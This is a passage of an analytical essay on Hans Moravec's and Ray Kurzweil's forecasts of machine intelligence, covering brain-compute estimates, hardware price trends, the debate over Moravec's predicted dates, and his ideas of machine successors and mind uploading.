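John McCarthy, who ran the laboratory and supervised Moravec, disagreed. Moravec later said that McCarthy had started the Stanford project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade, in a statement quoted by the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy (2016). In *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec*, written within weeks of the essay, McCarthy (1976) doubted that the field's current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even on computers a billion times as powerful. He thought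 existing computers could do it with good enough programs, but conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

McCarthy then used Moravec's own figures to argue against him. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each take 160,000 seconds, so a PDP-10 should be able to fully process one still picture in just under two days. A newer model would need about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so he should have been able to demonstrate the brute-force solution he said existed. McCarthy called the claim that such solutions were known for most AI problems "simply false".

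This is a strong objection to the claim that only speed was missing. Moravec's experience with the vehicle partly answers it, since a slow computer also makes the right program harder to find. In his 2000 essay *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec granted that a view like McCarthy's could seem plausible for reasoning, but he called it "preposterous for sensing".

### The retina calculation

In the 1980s Moravec made a new estimate for *Mind Children*. He started from a part of the nervous system whose work computers could already imitate, instead of counting neurons switching on and off. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, sets out the calculation.

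The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its cells compare the light falling on neighboring points and detect edges, spots and movement. About a million cells send the results to the brain, each reporting on its own patch of the image about ten times a second. Programmers who had worked on the same task for robots needed at least 100 computer instructions to produce one such result. The retina therefore does the work of

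1,000,000 results × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS. In the late 1980s that was about the speed of a Cray 2, the fastest commercial supercomputer.

Moravec then scaled the retina result up to the whole brain. He estimated that the brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume, because retinal neurons are unusually small. The first ratio gives 10^12 instructions per second and the second 10^14. He chose a compromise factor of 10,000, which gives 10^13.

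*When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (Moravec, 1998) used volume alone, which raised the estimate to 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS. Moravec explained why in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), an exchange with Hanson, Anders Sandberg and several other readers. He argued that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice as large, from the same material and energy, so he expected it to maximize computation per unit of volume, whatever the number of cells. A large neuron with ten thousand connections might compute as much as fifty small ones.

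Moravec's figure of 100,000 for the ratio of the brain's volume to the retina's was doubtful. He described the retina as half a millimeter thick and less than a centimeter square, which makes its volume at most 0.05 cubic centimeters. A brain of 1,500 cubic centimeters is 30,000 times as large as that, and the ratio reaches 100,000 only if the retina's area is about a third of a square centimeter. Anatomists put the area at around eleven square centimeters. With that area and Moravec's thickness, the brain is only about 3,000 times as large as the retina, and his method gives roughly 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, less than his 1988 estimate.

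Another objection, from Sandberg, was that the retina is flat and highly regular, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might do much more in the same space. He preferred to scale by neurons, and mistakenly concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten or a hundred times too small. By his own neuron counts, it is ten or a hundred times too large. A separate estimate of his did support a higher figure. It assumed that the cortex has 10^8 small columns of neurons, each connected to 1 percent of the others. That makes 10^14 links, and with 100 signals a second on each link, the brain handles 10^16 events a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that only the final result of a computation matters, "not the fuss in doing it", although he had counted that internal activity in his own 1976 estimate.

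The retina method estimates the computing power needed to do the brain's work, which may be much less than the power needed to simulate its cells. Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions a second allows only 1,000 a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He accepted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce a thousand precisely timed pulses a second. He had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons does together. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he called the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

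### Chess as a check

Moravec looked for independent support for his estimate in chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a computer with special chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov while examining 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue matched an ordinary machine running at about 3 million MIPS, or about one-thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency, and concluded that the match supported his estimate.

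Nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, however. With the 1988 estimate it would have been about a third, and with Sandberg's 10^16 about one part in 3,000. Neither is obviously absurd, so the match does not show which of the three estimates is right. The power needed for championship chess also depends on the program. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with a grandmaster's score while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second, or one ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate.

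### Do single neurons compute far more?

Paul Hughes, another of the 1998 commentators, thought Moravec had treated neurons as simple switches. Neurons contain networks of tiny protein tubes called microtubules, and Hughes argued that if these help the brain compute, the estimate must rise at least a hundredfold. Moravec answered that he had measured what a whole piece of nerve tissue achieves rather than starting from neurons, so his estimate already included the contribution of everything inside the cells. The physicist Włodzisław Duch added that microtubules occur in all complex cells, including those with no part in thinking.

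Moravec's answer works for the retina, whose output biologists know fairly well, but it works for the rest of the brain only if the average piece of brain tissue computes no more than a piece of retina of the same size. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) give some reason to doubt this in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*. They trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one large neuron from the cortex, and needed networks five to eight layers deep to predict its pulses to the millisecond. When they removed one type of receptor from the simulated cell, a much simpler network was enough. A brain may not need all of that precision to think, but an estimate based on the retina doesn't show whether it does.

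Estimates for copying each cell of a brain are much higher than Moravec's. In a 2008 roadmap for such copies, Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that a model in which neurons exchange pulses would need about 10^18 operations per second, and that one that also includes the electrical behavior within each cell would need about 10^22.

The most thorough later study is Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith compared several methods, including Moravec's approach of scaling up from a part whose function is known. Another method adds up the computation needed to model the signals between neurons and the processes inside them. It mostly gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second, a range that includes Kurzweil's 2005 figure of 10^16 cps. A third uses physics to set an upper limit, since erasing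 information takes a minimum amount of energy and the brain runs on about 20 watts. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to do everything a brain does, given the right software, and put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10 percent.

### The cost curve and the dates

To turn an estimate of brainpower into a date, Moravec needed a trend in the price of computing. In the 1970s he used transistors, which had cost $100 in 1951 and $1 in 1960. He found that the price fell tenfold every five years, and faster when a new mass market opened. He expected microprocessors to bring a hundredfold drop in the next five years and a tenfold drop in the five after that. A machine somewhat weaker than a PDP-10 already cost $1,000, and a million of these machines, costing $1 billion, would match a person. After the expected thousandfold drop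 over ten years, the same power would cost $1 million.

For *Mind Children*, Moravec plotted how much calculating power a dollar had bought since the start of the twentieth century. He included mechanical calculators and counted their operators' wages as part of the cost. He found a steady thousandfold improvement every twenty years, or a doubling every two years. By 1998 he had data on 150 machines and estimated that the doubling time had fallen from two years in the decades after World War II to 18 months in the 1980s and one year in the late 1990s.

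Moravec expected engineers to keep improving computers at the same pace. In the mid-1970s, experts gave many reasons why chips would soon stop improving, including heat, stray impurities and the wavelength of the light used to print them. Manufacturers solved these problems, often with methods that laboratories had already developed. Similar warnings in 1996 did not persuade him, and he expected new kinds of components to replace conventional transistors if necessary. The earlier success was encouraging but did not prove that the new problems could be solved.

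Moravec also considered price, because he didn't think anyone would use a rare supercomputer for work an inexpensive human could do. He therefore set the decisive date as when human-equivalent hardware would cost about $1,000. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), a summary of a chapter from *Robot*, put personal computers at just over 100 MIPS in 1997, about a millionth of his target. A millionfold gain takes twenty doublings, which would be complete in 2017 at one doubling a year, in 2027 at one every 18 months, and in 2037 at one every two years. His forecast of the 2020s therefore allowed for some slowing from the pace of the late 1990s, but not for a return to the older pace.

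| Forecast | Instructions per second needed | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–78 | About 10^12 | $1 million computer | Within ten years |
| 1976–78 | About 10^12 | Pocket calculator price | About 25 years away |
| 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10^13 | $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 computer | 2020s |
| 2004 | 10^14 | $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

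The last row comes from Moravec (2004), *Robot Predictions Evolution*, a short history of his own forecasts that doesn't always match the earlier texts. He remembered his forecasts of the 1970s as more cautious than they were. He recalled telling people in that decade that human-equivalent power would take about ten years, a few billion dollars and an effort like the Apollo moon program, and expecting by the end of the decade that a supercomputer would have it in about twenty years. But in the 1978 text he still predicted it within ten years for $1 million, and mentioned no national project. He also remembered scaling the retina by neuron count in *Mind Children*, although he had used the compromise between neurons and volume. He remembered predicting a $10,000 machine in 2020 or 2030, but the forecast in the book was a $1,000 machine by 2030.

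Between 1988 and 1998 Moravec multiplied the power he thought necessary by ten and hardly changed the date, because he also thought prices were falling faster. Even without that change, errors in the brain estimate have surprisingly little effect as long as the trend holds. If computing improves a thousandfold every twenty years, an estimate that is too low by a factor of k delays the date by

20 × log₁₀(k) / 3 years.

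A tenfold underestimate delays Moravec's hardware by 6.7 years, and a hundredfold underestimate delays it by 13. If Carlsmith's 10^15 is right, the delay is less than seven years, and even 10^21 means a delay of only 47 years. An underestimate by a factor of 10^10 would mean a delay of 67 years. With a doubling every year, all these delays would be half as long.

The assumed price trend is therefore a more serious weakness in the forecast than the estimate of the brain's computing power. If the doubling time lengthened to four years, the same errors in that estimate would delay the forecast date by twice as long. If prices stopped falling, even a tenfold error would leave the target out of reach. Today's hardware prices are a better test of Moravec's dates than any more precise estimate of the brain's computing power.

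### From fast hardware to intelligence

Moravec used the history of AI, his own field, to argue that a sufficiently powerful computer would be intelligent, which the estimate alone does not show. From 1960 to 1990 the power of computers grew a hundred-thousandfold, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS because researchers had less and less money for each machine. They went from $10 million computers in the 1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. After 1990 the computing power available to them doubled every year, and programs soon began to read text, recognize speech and steer vehicles across the country.

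Robot vision also improved with computing power. At 1 MIPS, programs could track a white line; at 10 MIPS, they could follow a complicated gray patch; and at 100 MIPS, they could follow a road. Moravec saw computing power as "the pacing factor" for AI.

Hanson questioned whether this applied to the whole field. He pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because those problems obviously needed fast machines. They had chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew, and they blamed slow progress on the huge amount of knowledge someone would have to enter. Success on the first group of problems is weak evidence about the second. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second "as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge", which concedes part of Hanson's point. Hanson asked whether faster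 hardware would also speed up the gathering of that knowledge, but he got no direct answer.

Hanson also asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or the best one available. If it depended on each researcher's computing power, a funder could speed it up by dismissing most researchers and giving their budgets to the rest. Moravec worked through a simple model with 1,000 researchers, each of whom costs $100,000 a year and uses a computer that costs the same. If computing costs halve every year, they get human-level hardware in year 20. Halving the number of researchers and doubling each one's computing power moves the date to year 19. With 125 researchers the date is year 17, and with ten it is year 14. But Moravec did not believe that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in time. Many advances depend on luck, he wrote, and "luck depends on having enough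 lottery tickets". So in his model hardware sets the earliest possible date, and whether researchers meet it depends on how many experiments they can carry out.

Duch pointed out that Japan's Fifth Generation project had promised enormous numbers of logical inferences per second and had achieved little. He thought a machine needed the right structure as well as speed. The disagreement continued in 2026, when New Savanna's *The compute theory of everything* reprinted part of an essay by Samuel Albanie. Albanie had spent months at Oxford designing specialized vision systems, but in 2021 a simple system trained with far more computing power did better. He took this as support for Moravec's 1976 essay. The blog's author replied, much as Duch had, that enough computing power is necessary but not sufficient.

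Albanie's example comes from vision, where Hanson would have expected speed to matter. Language is a harder test, and later evidence from it favors Moravec more than Hanson's objection suggested. Large language models get much of their knowledge from training on text, so more computing power does help to produce knowledge, though only because people had already written the text. In 1998 Moravec had described a similar process, in which large computers at a factory would learn from big collections of examples and the results would be copied into many smaller machines.

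### The dispute over what Moravec predicted

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) used Moravec as his first example of a mistake he thought forecasters kept repeating. In an imaginary conversation set in 1988, Moravec predicts that strong AI will arrive "in 2010 or thereabouts". Yudkowsky's character objects that computers and brains use their resources differently. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect human-level AI as soon as computers could draw 20 watts. Yudkowsky saw no better reason to expect it once a computer matches the brain's operations per second.

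Several readers replied that Moravec had never made this prediction. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, traced it to the sentence in *Mind Children* about a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. The writer Gwern Branwen similarly read the 1998 paper as a forecast of affordable hardware, with serious research beginning only once that hardware was available. Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, looked through *Mind Children* and found predictions of human-equivalent power on a personal computer in forty years and of machines surpassing people in every important way within fifty. Yudkowsky suggested that Moravec might have changed a failing argument between 1988 and 1998.

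The critics are right about 2010. In 1988 Moravec gave that date for a supercomputer, and he expected such machines to be too expensive for AI research. But he predicted more than hardware. *After Life* predicts that robots with rich simulations of the world will be ready for humanlike reasoning by about 2030, and in the 1998 commentary Moravec wrote that he was happy to keep "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020". His clearest failure was his prediction in the 1970s that, if software kept pace, machines able to think as well as humans would begin to appear within ten years. Neither such machines nor a $1 million computer of the necessary power had arrived by 1988.

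Carl Shulman, another participant, answered the comparison with watts by arguing that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude over the history of AI while the number of researchers had grown by only a few, so computing power was the natural basis for a forecast. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, objected that a steady number of researchers still produces a growing stock of ideas. She asked whether any realistic increase in computing power would let the search methods of old chess programs match AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, or let 1960s-style chatbots compete with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Her examples show why the trend in hardware prices alone cannot predict when machines will become intelligent.

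Moravec's figure also covers only the computing power needed to run a mind once it has been built. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy tried to estimate how much it would take to train one, using Carlsmith's work on the brain as one input. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports her results as a 10 percent chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. Yudkowsky rejected her method, as he had rejected Moravec's, but he expected AI sooner than she did.

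## Moravec's machine successors and the transfer of minds

Moravec thought machines with the power of a brain would take over every essential kind of work and go on to settle the universe. He considered this a success for humanity, because he counted the machines as its descendants.

### Culture as a second heredity

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) wrote that human beings have two kinds of heredity. Parents pass on genes, and people also pass on language, skills and knowledge through example, speech, books and, lately, machines. He argued that this cultural inheritance already contains far more information than the genes and changes much faster. Culture has so far needed human bodies to carry it, but fully intelligent robots would allow it to continue without biology. Moravec called such robots "the children of our minds" because they would learn human skills and grow up among human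 values.

In *After Life*, Moravec presented this as the latest in a series of changes that sped up evolution. Like Vinge a few years later, he contrasted slow natural selection with foresight. He also included learning, which doesn't need a new body for each experiment, and communication, which spreads discoveries. Information machinery sped up the process again, and engineers now rediscover in years what natural selection took millions of years to produce.

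Most of these ideas were already in Moravec's essays of the 1970s. In the 1978 version of *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, which he had begun in July 1976, he predicted that "a direct descendant of our culture, but not our genes" would inherit the universe. His reasons were largely economic. Machines as clever as people would cost less to produce and maintain, could work in space without air or gravity, and could improve their own designs, much as in Good's intelligence explosion. He expected the first societies in space to include people, but those with the most machines per person would grow fastest, and the people would become a "parasitic drag". In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), he compared the Apollo program, which put people on the Moon for $40 billion, with Viking, which landed machines on Mars for $1 billion.

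He also explained why he thought nobody would stop the process. If the United States alone gave up technological development, it would lose to Soviet arms or to the economic success of its trading partners. Vinge made a similar argument fifteen years later. If the whole human race gave it up, Moravec argued, an asteroid, a new virus or some other disaster would almost certainly kill everyone eventually. He offered the consolation that the machines would keep the information in human minds and genes, and could recreate living people from it if needed. Everyone dies anyway, he wrote, so people should be glad to see their culture become as strong as possible.

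The argument about disasters gives people a reason to want capable machines, but not a reason to make way for them, and calling the machines children doesn't settle whether they should. The amount of information in a culture doesn't show which parts of human life are worth continuing. Moravec expected the machines to compete for territory and materials. Competition favors values that help a machine expand, even if no human ever held them, so the machines might keep a complete record of human values without acting on any of them.

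### Robots that repeat the evolution of animals

Moravec expected these successors to develop in roughly the same order as animals because of a result that surprised AI researchers in the early 1970s. Groups at Stanford and MIT attached cameras and mechanical arms to computers whose programs could already reason about as well as college freshmen. The best of these robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and they often failed completely. The gap between reasoning and physical skill remained in 1991. Carnegie Mellon had produced two desk-sized computers that played chess at the level of the world's top 100 players, but a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would have been complex and unreliable.

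Moravec estimated that an average computer in 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perceiving and acting in the world. Researchers now call this contrast Moravec's paradox. He explained that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve seeing and moving, but perhaps less than 100,000 years to improve abstract reasoning. People don't notice how good they are at the older skills because everyone has them. He therefore wanted engineers to build perception and movement first and add reasoning at the end.

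| Generation | Expected dates | New ability | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | Gets around and handles objects under a fixed program | Reptile |
| Second | 2010–2020 | Learns from success and failure | Small mammal |
| Third | 2020–2030 | Simulates its actions before taking them | Monkey |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | Reasons about its simulated world | Human |
| Mind children | From 2050 | Replace people in every essential task | Beyond human |

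Moravec illustrated the generations with a robot making beef Stroganoff. If a first-generation robot bangs its elbow while chopping, the owner has to find it another place to work or ask the manufacturer for a fix. A second-generation robot has several ways of doing each step, each with a numerical desirability rating. "Pain" programs lower the ratings of recent choices after a collision, and "pleasure" programs raise them after a success, so the robot gradually learns to chop with its other hand. A third-generation robot simulates the whole recipe before it starts to cook and learns from the simulated collisions. The simulation also describes the room in a form that reasoning programs can use far more easily than raw camera images. Joining such a robot to a reasoning program would produce the fourth generation.

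In *After Life*, Moravec noted a danger in this kind of learning. The robot also learns to avoid whatever usually comes before trouble, then whatever comes before that. If the warnings do not weaken as the chain gets longer, they can become a disabling phobia, and signals of success can become an addiction.

Moravec's starting date for first-generation robots relied on specialized circuits as well as his usual trend in computing costs. The robots would need about a thousand times the computing power of robots at the time, an improvement that normally took twenty years. Moravec thought ten years would be enough, because specialized circuits could do much of the work in vision and planning a hundred times as efficiently. His trend gives about a thirtyfold gain in ten years, and the circuits would make up the rest if they could take over most of the work.

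In *Robot* (1999), Moravec kept the four generations but dated them to about 2010, 2020, 2030 and 2040, the late end of his earlier ranges. He compared them with a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human being. He also wrote much more about how people would live once machines did all the work, which he had discussed six years earlier at the symposium where Vinge gave his paper.

### Retirement on Earth

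NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), the proceedings of that symposium, contains Vinge's paper, Moravec's *The Universal Robot*, and the transcript of a panel on which both men sat. Moravec told the audience that companies would automate every job, from the president down to the factory floor, but would still pay taxes, which would support everyone. "We are just retired," he said. Production would move into space and leave the Earth as something like a nature preserve. Carol Stoker, a NASA researcher on the panel, asked whether people really wanted machines that would put them out of business. Moravec answered that people evolved to live in tribes of about 200 and might be happier living somewhat like hunter-gatherers again, with robots providing what they needed.

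Myron Krueger, a pioneer of virtual reality, saw no reason for the machines to compete. They would have no drive to reproduce, and he suspected that they would cooperate and stagnate unless someone programmed them to do otherwise. Moravec replied that the companies that expanded most would come to dominate, as long as there was some variation among them. Vinge added that the first successful robots would probably come from people with a motive to make them competitive. Moravec and Vinge explained how competition could start, but they assumed that no law or agreement would restrain it. A company that supports retired humans has less to spend on expansion than one that doesn't, so the pensions would be insecure unless someone made all the companies pay.

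### Moving a mind out of its brain

Moravec knew that some people would not be content to watch. He had already ruled out two simpler ways for them to join the machines. Genetic engineers might design better people, but their bodies would still consist of protein, which is stable only in a narrow range of temperatures and pressures, and their neurons would still be slow. A surgeon might transplant a brain into a robot body, but its intelligence would remain limited. The mind therefore had to leave the brain. *After Life* describes the operation in these steps:

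1. The patient lies awake beside a computer that has no program. A robot surgeon opens the skull and places a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain.
2. The hand scans the first few millimeters, recording the chemical structure and the pulses that pass among the neurons.
3. The surgeon writes a program that models the top layer and gives it the same inputs that the real tissue receives.
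4. The surgeon and the patient compare the program's signals with those of the tissue, and the surgeon adjusts the program until they match almost perfectly.
5. The patient presses a button that replaces the tissue's output with the program's. The patient should feel no difference.
6. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent and removes the layer of tissue, which no longer has any effect.
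7. The hand sinks a fraction of a millimeter, and the surgeon repeats the process until the skull is empty. The old body dies, and the computer gets a new one.

The patient never loses consciousness, or even a train of thought. In Moravec's essays of the 1970s, the surgeon replaced clumps of about 100 neurons. Moravec then assumed that the brain had 40 billion neurons, so the operation would take 400 million replacements, or almost 13 years at one per second. Replacing layers half a millimeter thick would reduce the number to a few hundred.

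### What the operation shows about identity

In *Mind Children*, Moravec defended what he called pattern identity, the view that a person is the pattern and process of a mind, whatever matter carries it. The opposing view is that a person is a particular body or brain. He pointed out that people replace most of their atoms during their lives and remain the same people. The operation supports his view similarly. Replacing one thin layer of the brain with a program that does the same work does not seem to kill the patient, and neither does replacing the next. If no step kills the patient, the patient survives the replacement of the whole brain. Since only the pattern lasts throughout, the person must be the pattern.

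Small steps can add up to a large change, as when a man goes bald. A supporter of Moravec can reply that the bald man looks different, while the patient still thinks and acts as before.

The button is a weaker test than it looks, because the program sends the rest of the brain the same signals the tissue would have sent. The patient would report no difference even if some conscious experience had disappeared. The philosopher John Searle described such a case in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). As chips replace a patient's brain, he finds himself going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly describing what is in front of him. David Chalmers replied in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) that if the chips do everything the neurons did, nothing in the brain could produce the patient's new thoughts of alarm. The patient would have to lose his experience while sincerely believing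 it was as vivid as ever, which Chalmers found very implausible. His argument is a good reason to doubt Searle's story, but no instrument could check which of them is right.

Even if the patient survives, the operation does not prove pattern identity, because it preserves an unbroken stream of mental activity along with the pattern. Someone who believes that survival depends on unbroken activity can accept every step of the operation and still deny that a recording of the pattern, started up a year later, would be the patient. Moravec needed the stronger view, pattern identity, because most of the advantages he promised depend on copying and storing minds.

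### Copies, backups and shared memories

The simplest of these advantages is a second copy. Moravec wrote that the program could run on several machines and produce two or more "thinking, feeling versions of you". But if both versions are the patient, they should also be the same person as each other, yet within minutes they would have different experiences, and one might die while the other lives. A person could perhaps be like a novel, a single work with many copies, but that probably wouldn't comfort a copy about to be shut down. Derek Parfit offered a better answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that neither copy could be strictly identical to the original, but that each would have what matters in survival, such as the original's memories and character. On this view, the transfer may be worth having, as Moravec thought, even though he was wrong about identity.

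Moravec also proposed keeping a copy of the patient's mind on a medium such as magnetic tape. If an accident destroys the patient's machine, someone can load the tape into another one, and the result is the patient without any experiences since the recording. This resembles amnesia, and people survive losing a month's memories. But suppose a rescue team loads the tape and then finds the patient alive. The restored mind is now an extra copy, though it is identical to the one that would exist if the patient had died. Whether it is the patient seems to depend on what happened to the mind in the damaged machine. Moravec could say that both are continuations of the patient, but the one in the damaged machine might still be afraid to die. He claimed that enough backups would make permanent death very unlikely. This is true of the pattern, but it reassures only people who already accept pattern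 identity.

Copies could later combine their memories. Each memory would have a label showing which body it came from, much as ordinary memories include a sense of time and place. Moravec thought different people could merge memories in the same way and considered this a superior form of communication. Nobody could hold all of civilization's knowledge, so people would keep exchanging their own memories and skills for better ones. Eventually they would remember mostly other people's experiences. In the 1978 version, Moravec wrote that the idea of "you" would become fuzzy and that larger, communal egos would replace it.

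Moravec compared this to the way people already learn from one another, but taking on other people's memories conflicts with the purpose of the transfer, which he had proposed for people who wanted to take part in the future themselves. If a person is a pattern, a mind made mostly of other people's memories is no longer the original person. The case is easier to explain on Parfit's view, because what matters in survival can weaken by degrees, but on that view the transfer only postpones the patient's disappearance.

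### Kurzweil's dilemma

Kurzweil was more doubtful about copies than Moravec was. *celebrating* (Kurzweil, 2020), a selection of his essays for the fifteenth anniversary of *The Singularity Is Near*, includes "Who am I — What am I", which begins with the same argument about matter. He writes that the particles in his body change within weeks and only their pattern lasts, like the pattern water makes as it flows past rocks in a stream. This exaggerates the turnover, since neurons keep their DNA for life and some of their proteins for years. The argument doesn't need the exaggeration, because few people would think that replacing those molecules too would create a new person.

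Kurzweil then imagines that someone scans and copies him while he sleeps. The copy has all his memories and can convince everyone that it is Ray Kurzweil, but the original may not know that it exists. If someone told him in the morning that his old body was no longer necessary, he "may beg to differ". He concludes that the copy is not him, and that copying him and destroying the original would be the end of him. But gradual replacement has the same result, a new Kurzweil and no old one, so he reasons that it must be the end of him as well. His body already replaces itself gradually, which would mean that someone else is constantly taking his place, and he does not resolve this dilemma.

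His claim that the two procedures are equivalent is the doubtful step. They have the same result, but gradual replacement never produces two Kurzweils at once and never interrupts his mental activity. Anyone who thinks survival depends on that continuity can deny that the copy is Kurzweil and still accept that he survives both gradual replacement and the ordinary renewal of his body. This view has its own difficulty, because a surgeon could replace the brain in a thousand steps, in ten or in two, and it is hard to say at which number the patient would no longer survive.

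Kurzweil treats the question as one about consciousness, which he thinks nobody can detect from outside without making philosophical assumptions. He expects people to accept machines as conscious once the machines behave convincingly enough, but calls this a political and psychological prediction that science cannot verify. Friends of Moravec's patient might accept the new body in the same way, but that would be equally poor evidence that the patient had survived.

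### Life after the transition

*Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec's other text in the NASA volume, describes where transferred people would end up. In his scenario, machines spread through space until little open territory is left, then compete by using matter more efficiently. The inhabited universe becomes a vast computer in which programs trade their discoveries for memory and processing time. Moravec estimated that a human mind would fit into 10^15 bits, and that a simulated body and surroundings would take a thousand times as much. If engineers could store one bit in every 100 atoms, the solar system's 10^56 atoms would have room for 10^30 cities of a million people each.

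Human minds would do badly there. They would need simulated bodies, because people who lose all sensation begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours. Moravec compared them to a person in a heavy diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. To keep up, they would discard the simulated body, then replace one mental process after another with programs bought from the machines. The patient who had the operation to avoid being left behind would eventually become much like the machines. Moravec wrote that the resulting mind might be wonderful, but nobody could consider it human.

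The audience questioned whether practically immortal minds would still compete. Some suggested that a huge collective mind might get stuck in its own bureaucracy, or that machines able to give themselves pleasure at will might lose interest in everything else. Moravec's reply to Krueger also applies to these objections, since a few machines that kept expanding would soon outnumber the contented ones. But the reply fails if every machine loses interest, or if the contented ones can stop the rest.

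These forecasts contradict Vinge less than they seem to. He had told the same symposium that human models of the world would fail once superhuman minds arrived, and Moravec also wrote that the affairs of such minds would be as far from human concerns as human affairs are from those of bacteria. Moravec's detailed descriptions were mostly of their circumstances, such as limited matter, the speed of light and competition for resources. Competition is the least certain of these, because superhuman minds could perhaps agree to end it, and Vinge thought people could not predict that kind of decision.

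## Kurzweil's first two books on AI: The Age of Intelligent Machines and The Age of Spiritual Machines

Kurzweil, like Moravec, came to the subject by trying to make machines perceive. Moravec had worked on robot vision, and Kurzweil had worked on recognizing print and speech. Kurzweil's first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), is a survey of artificial intelligence with forecasts toward the end. In his next book on the subject, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the forecasts take up a third of the main text and are based on a theory of how the universe develops.

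### Reading machines and pattern recognition

According to the magazine profile *Kurzweil's law* (2001), the teenage Kurzweil appeared on the television show *I've Got a Secret* in 1965 with a computer he had built that composed music by imitating patterns in existing pieces. After graduating from MIT in 1970, he founded several companies to develop and sell his inventions.

In Kurzweil's reading machine of the mid-1970s, a scanner turned the page into an image, one program identified the letters, another worked out how to pronounce the words, and a synthesizer spoke them. Identifying the letters was the difficult part. Most machines of the time compared each mark with stored templates, so they could read only a few typefaces, but a blind person needs to read whatever book is at hand. Kurzweil's program instead looked for features that a letter keeps from one typeface to the next. A capital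 A, for example, nearly always has an enclosed space at the top and an opening at the bottom.

The same problem is worse in speech. No two people pronounce a word in exactly the same way, and speakers run their words together. Early recognition software needed a pause after every word and had only a small vocabulary. Kurzweil reported that by the late 1990s the best systems could transcribe continuous speech with a vocabulary of 60,000 words about as accurately as a human typist.

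This work led Kurzweil to see human intelligence mainly as pattern recognition, the ability to find what matters among irrelevant variations. He thought the brain did this through millions of processes running at once, and that engineers could build machines that worked the same way. However, his own products show how far pattern recognition can go without understanding. His reading machine could pronounce a whole novel without any information about what happened in it.

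### The survey of 1990

*The Age of Intelligent Machines*, an illustrated book of 565 pages, shares its title with a documentary film that Kurzweil made in 1987. The prologue compares the spread of intelligent machines to a second industrial revolution, which extends the power of the mind as the first extended the power of muscle. Kurzweil then traces the philosophical, mathematical, mechanical and electronic roots of AI and describes its methods and uses. He reaches the world chess championship and the Turing test only after page 400. The final chapters discuss how the technology may affect areas such as warfare and people's concept of themselves.

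The book includes articles by 23 invited contributors alongside Kurzweil's own text. The publisher's synopsis, as quoted by the bookseller Blackwell's, lists many of the leading figures in AI at the time, including Marvin Minsky, Allen Newell, Seymour Papert, Edward Feigenbaum and Roger Schank. The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Margaret Boden also contributed, as did the painter Harold Cohen, who had programmed a computer to draw. Another contributor, Kazuhiro Fuchi, directed the Fifth Generation project, which Duch later cited to Moravec as a warning. The contributors disagreed about a good deal, and Kurzweil let their disagreements stand. The Association of American Publishers named the book the most outstanding computer science book of 1990, according to a notice in Publishers Weekly (1992).

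Kurzweil defined artificial intelligence as the art of making machines do things that require intelligence when people do them. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig later quoted this definition in their standard AI textbook. It is practical because anyone can check whether a machine does the task. But it leaves open what intelligence is, whether the machine does the task the way a person would, and whether it experiences anything while doing it. Searle criticizes the 1999 book for these omissions.

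The most famous forecast concerns chess. Chess players have ratings based on their results, and Kurzweil noticed that the best programs were gaining about 45 points a year while the best human rating hardly moved. At that pace, a program 450 points behind the champion would catch up in ten years. By his later account in *The Singularity Is Near*, he projected that the best program would match the best human in 1998. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Kurzweil also expected people to respond to the human champion's defeat by deciding that chess had never been very important.

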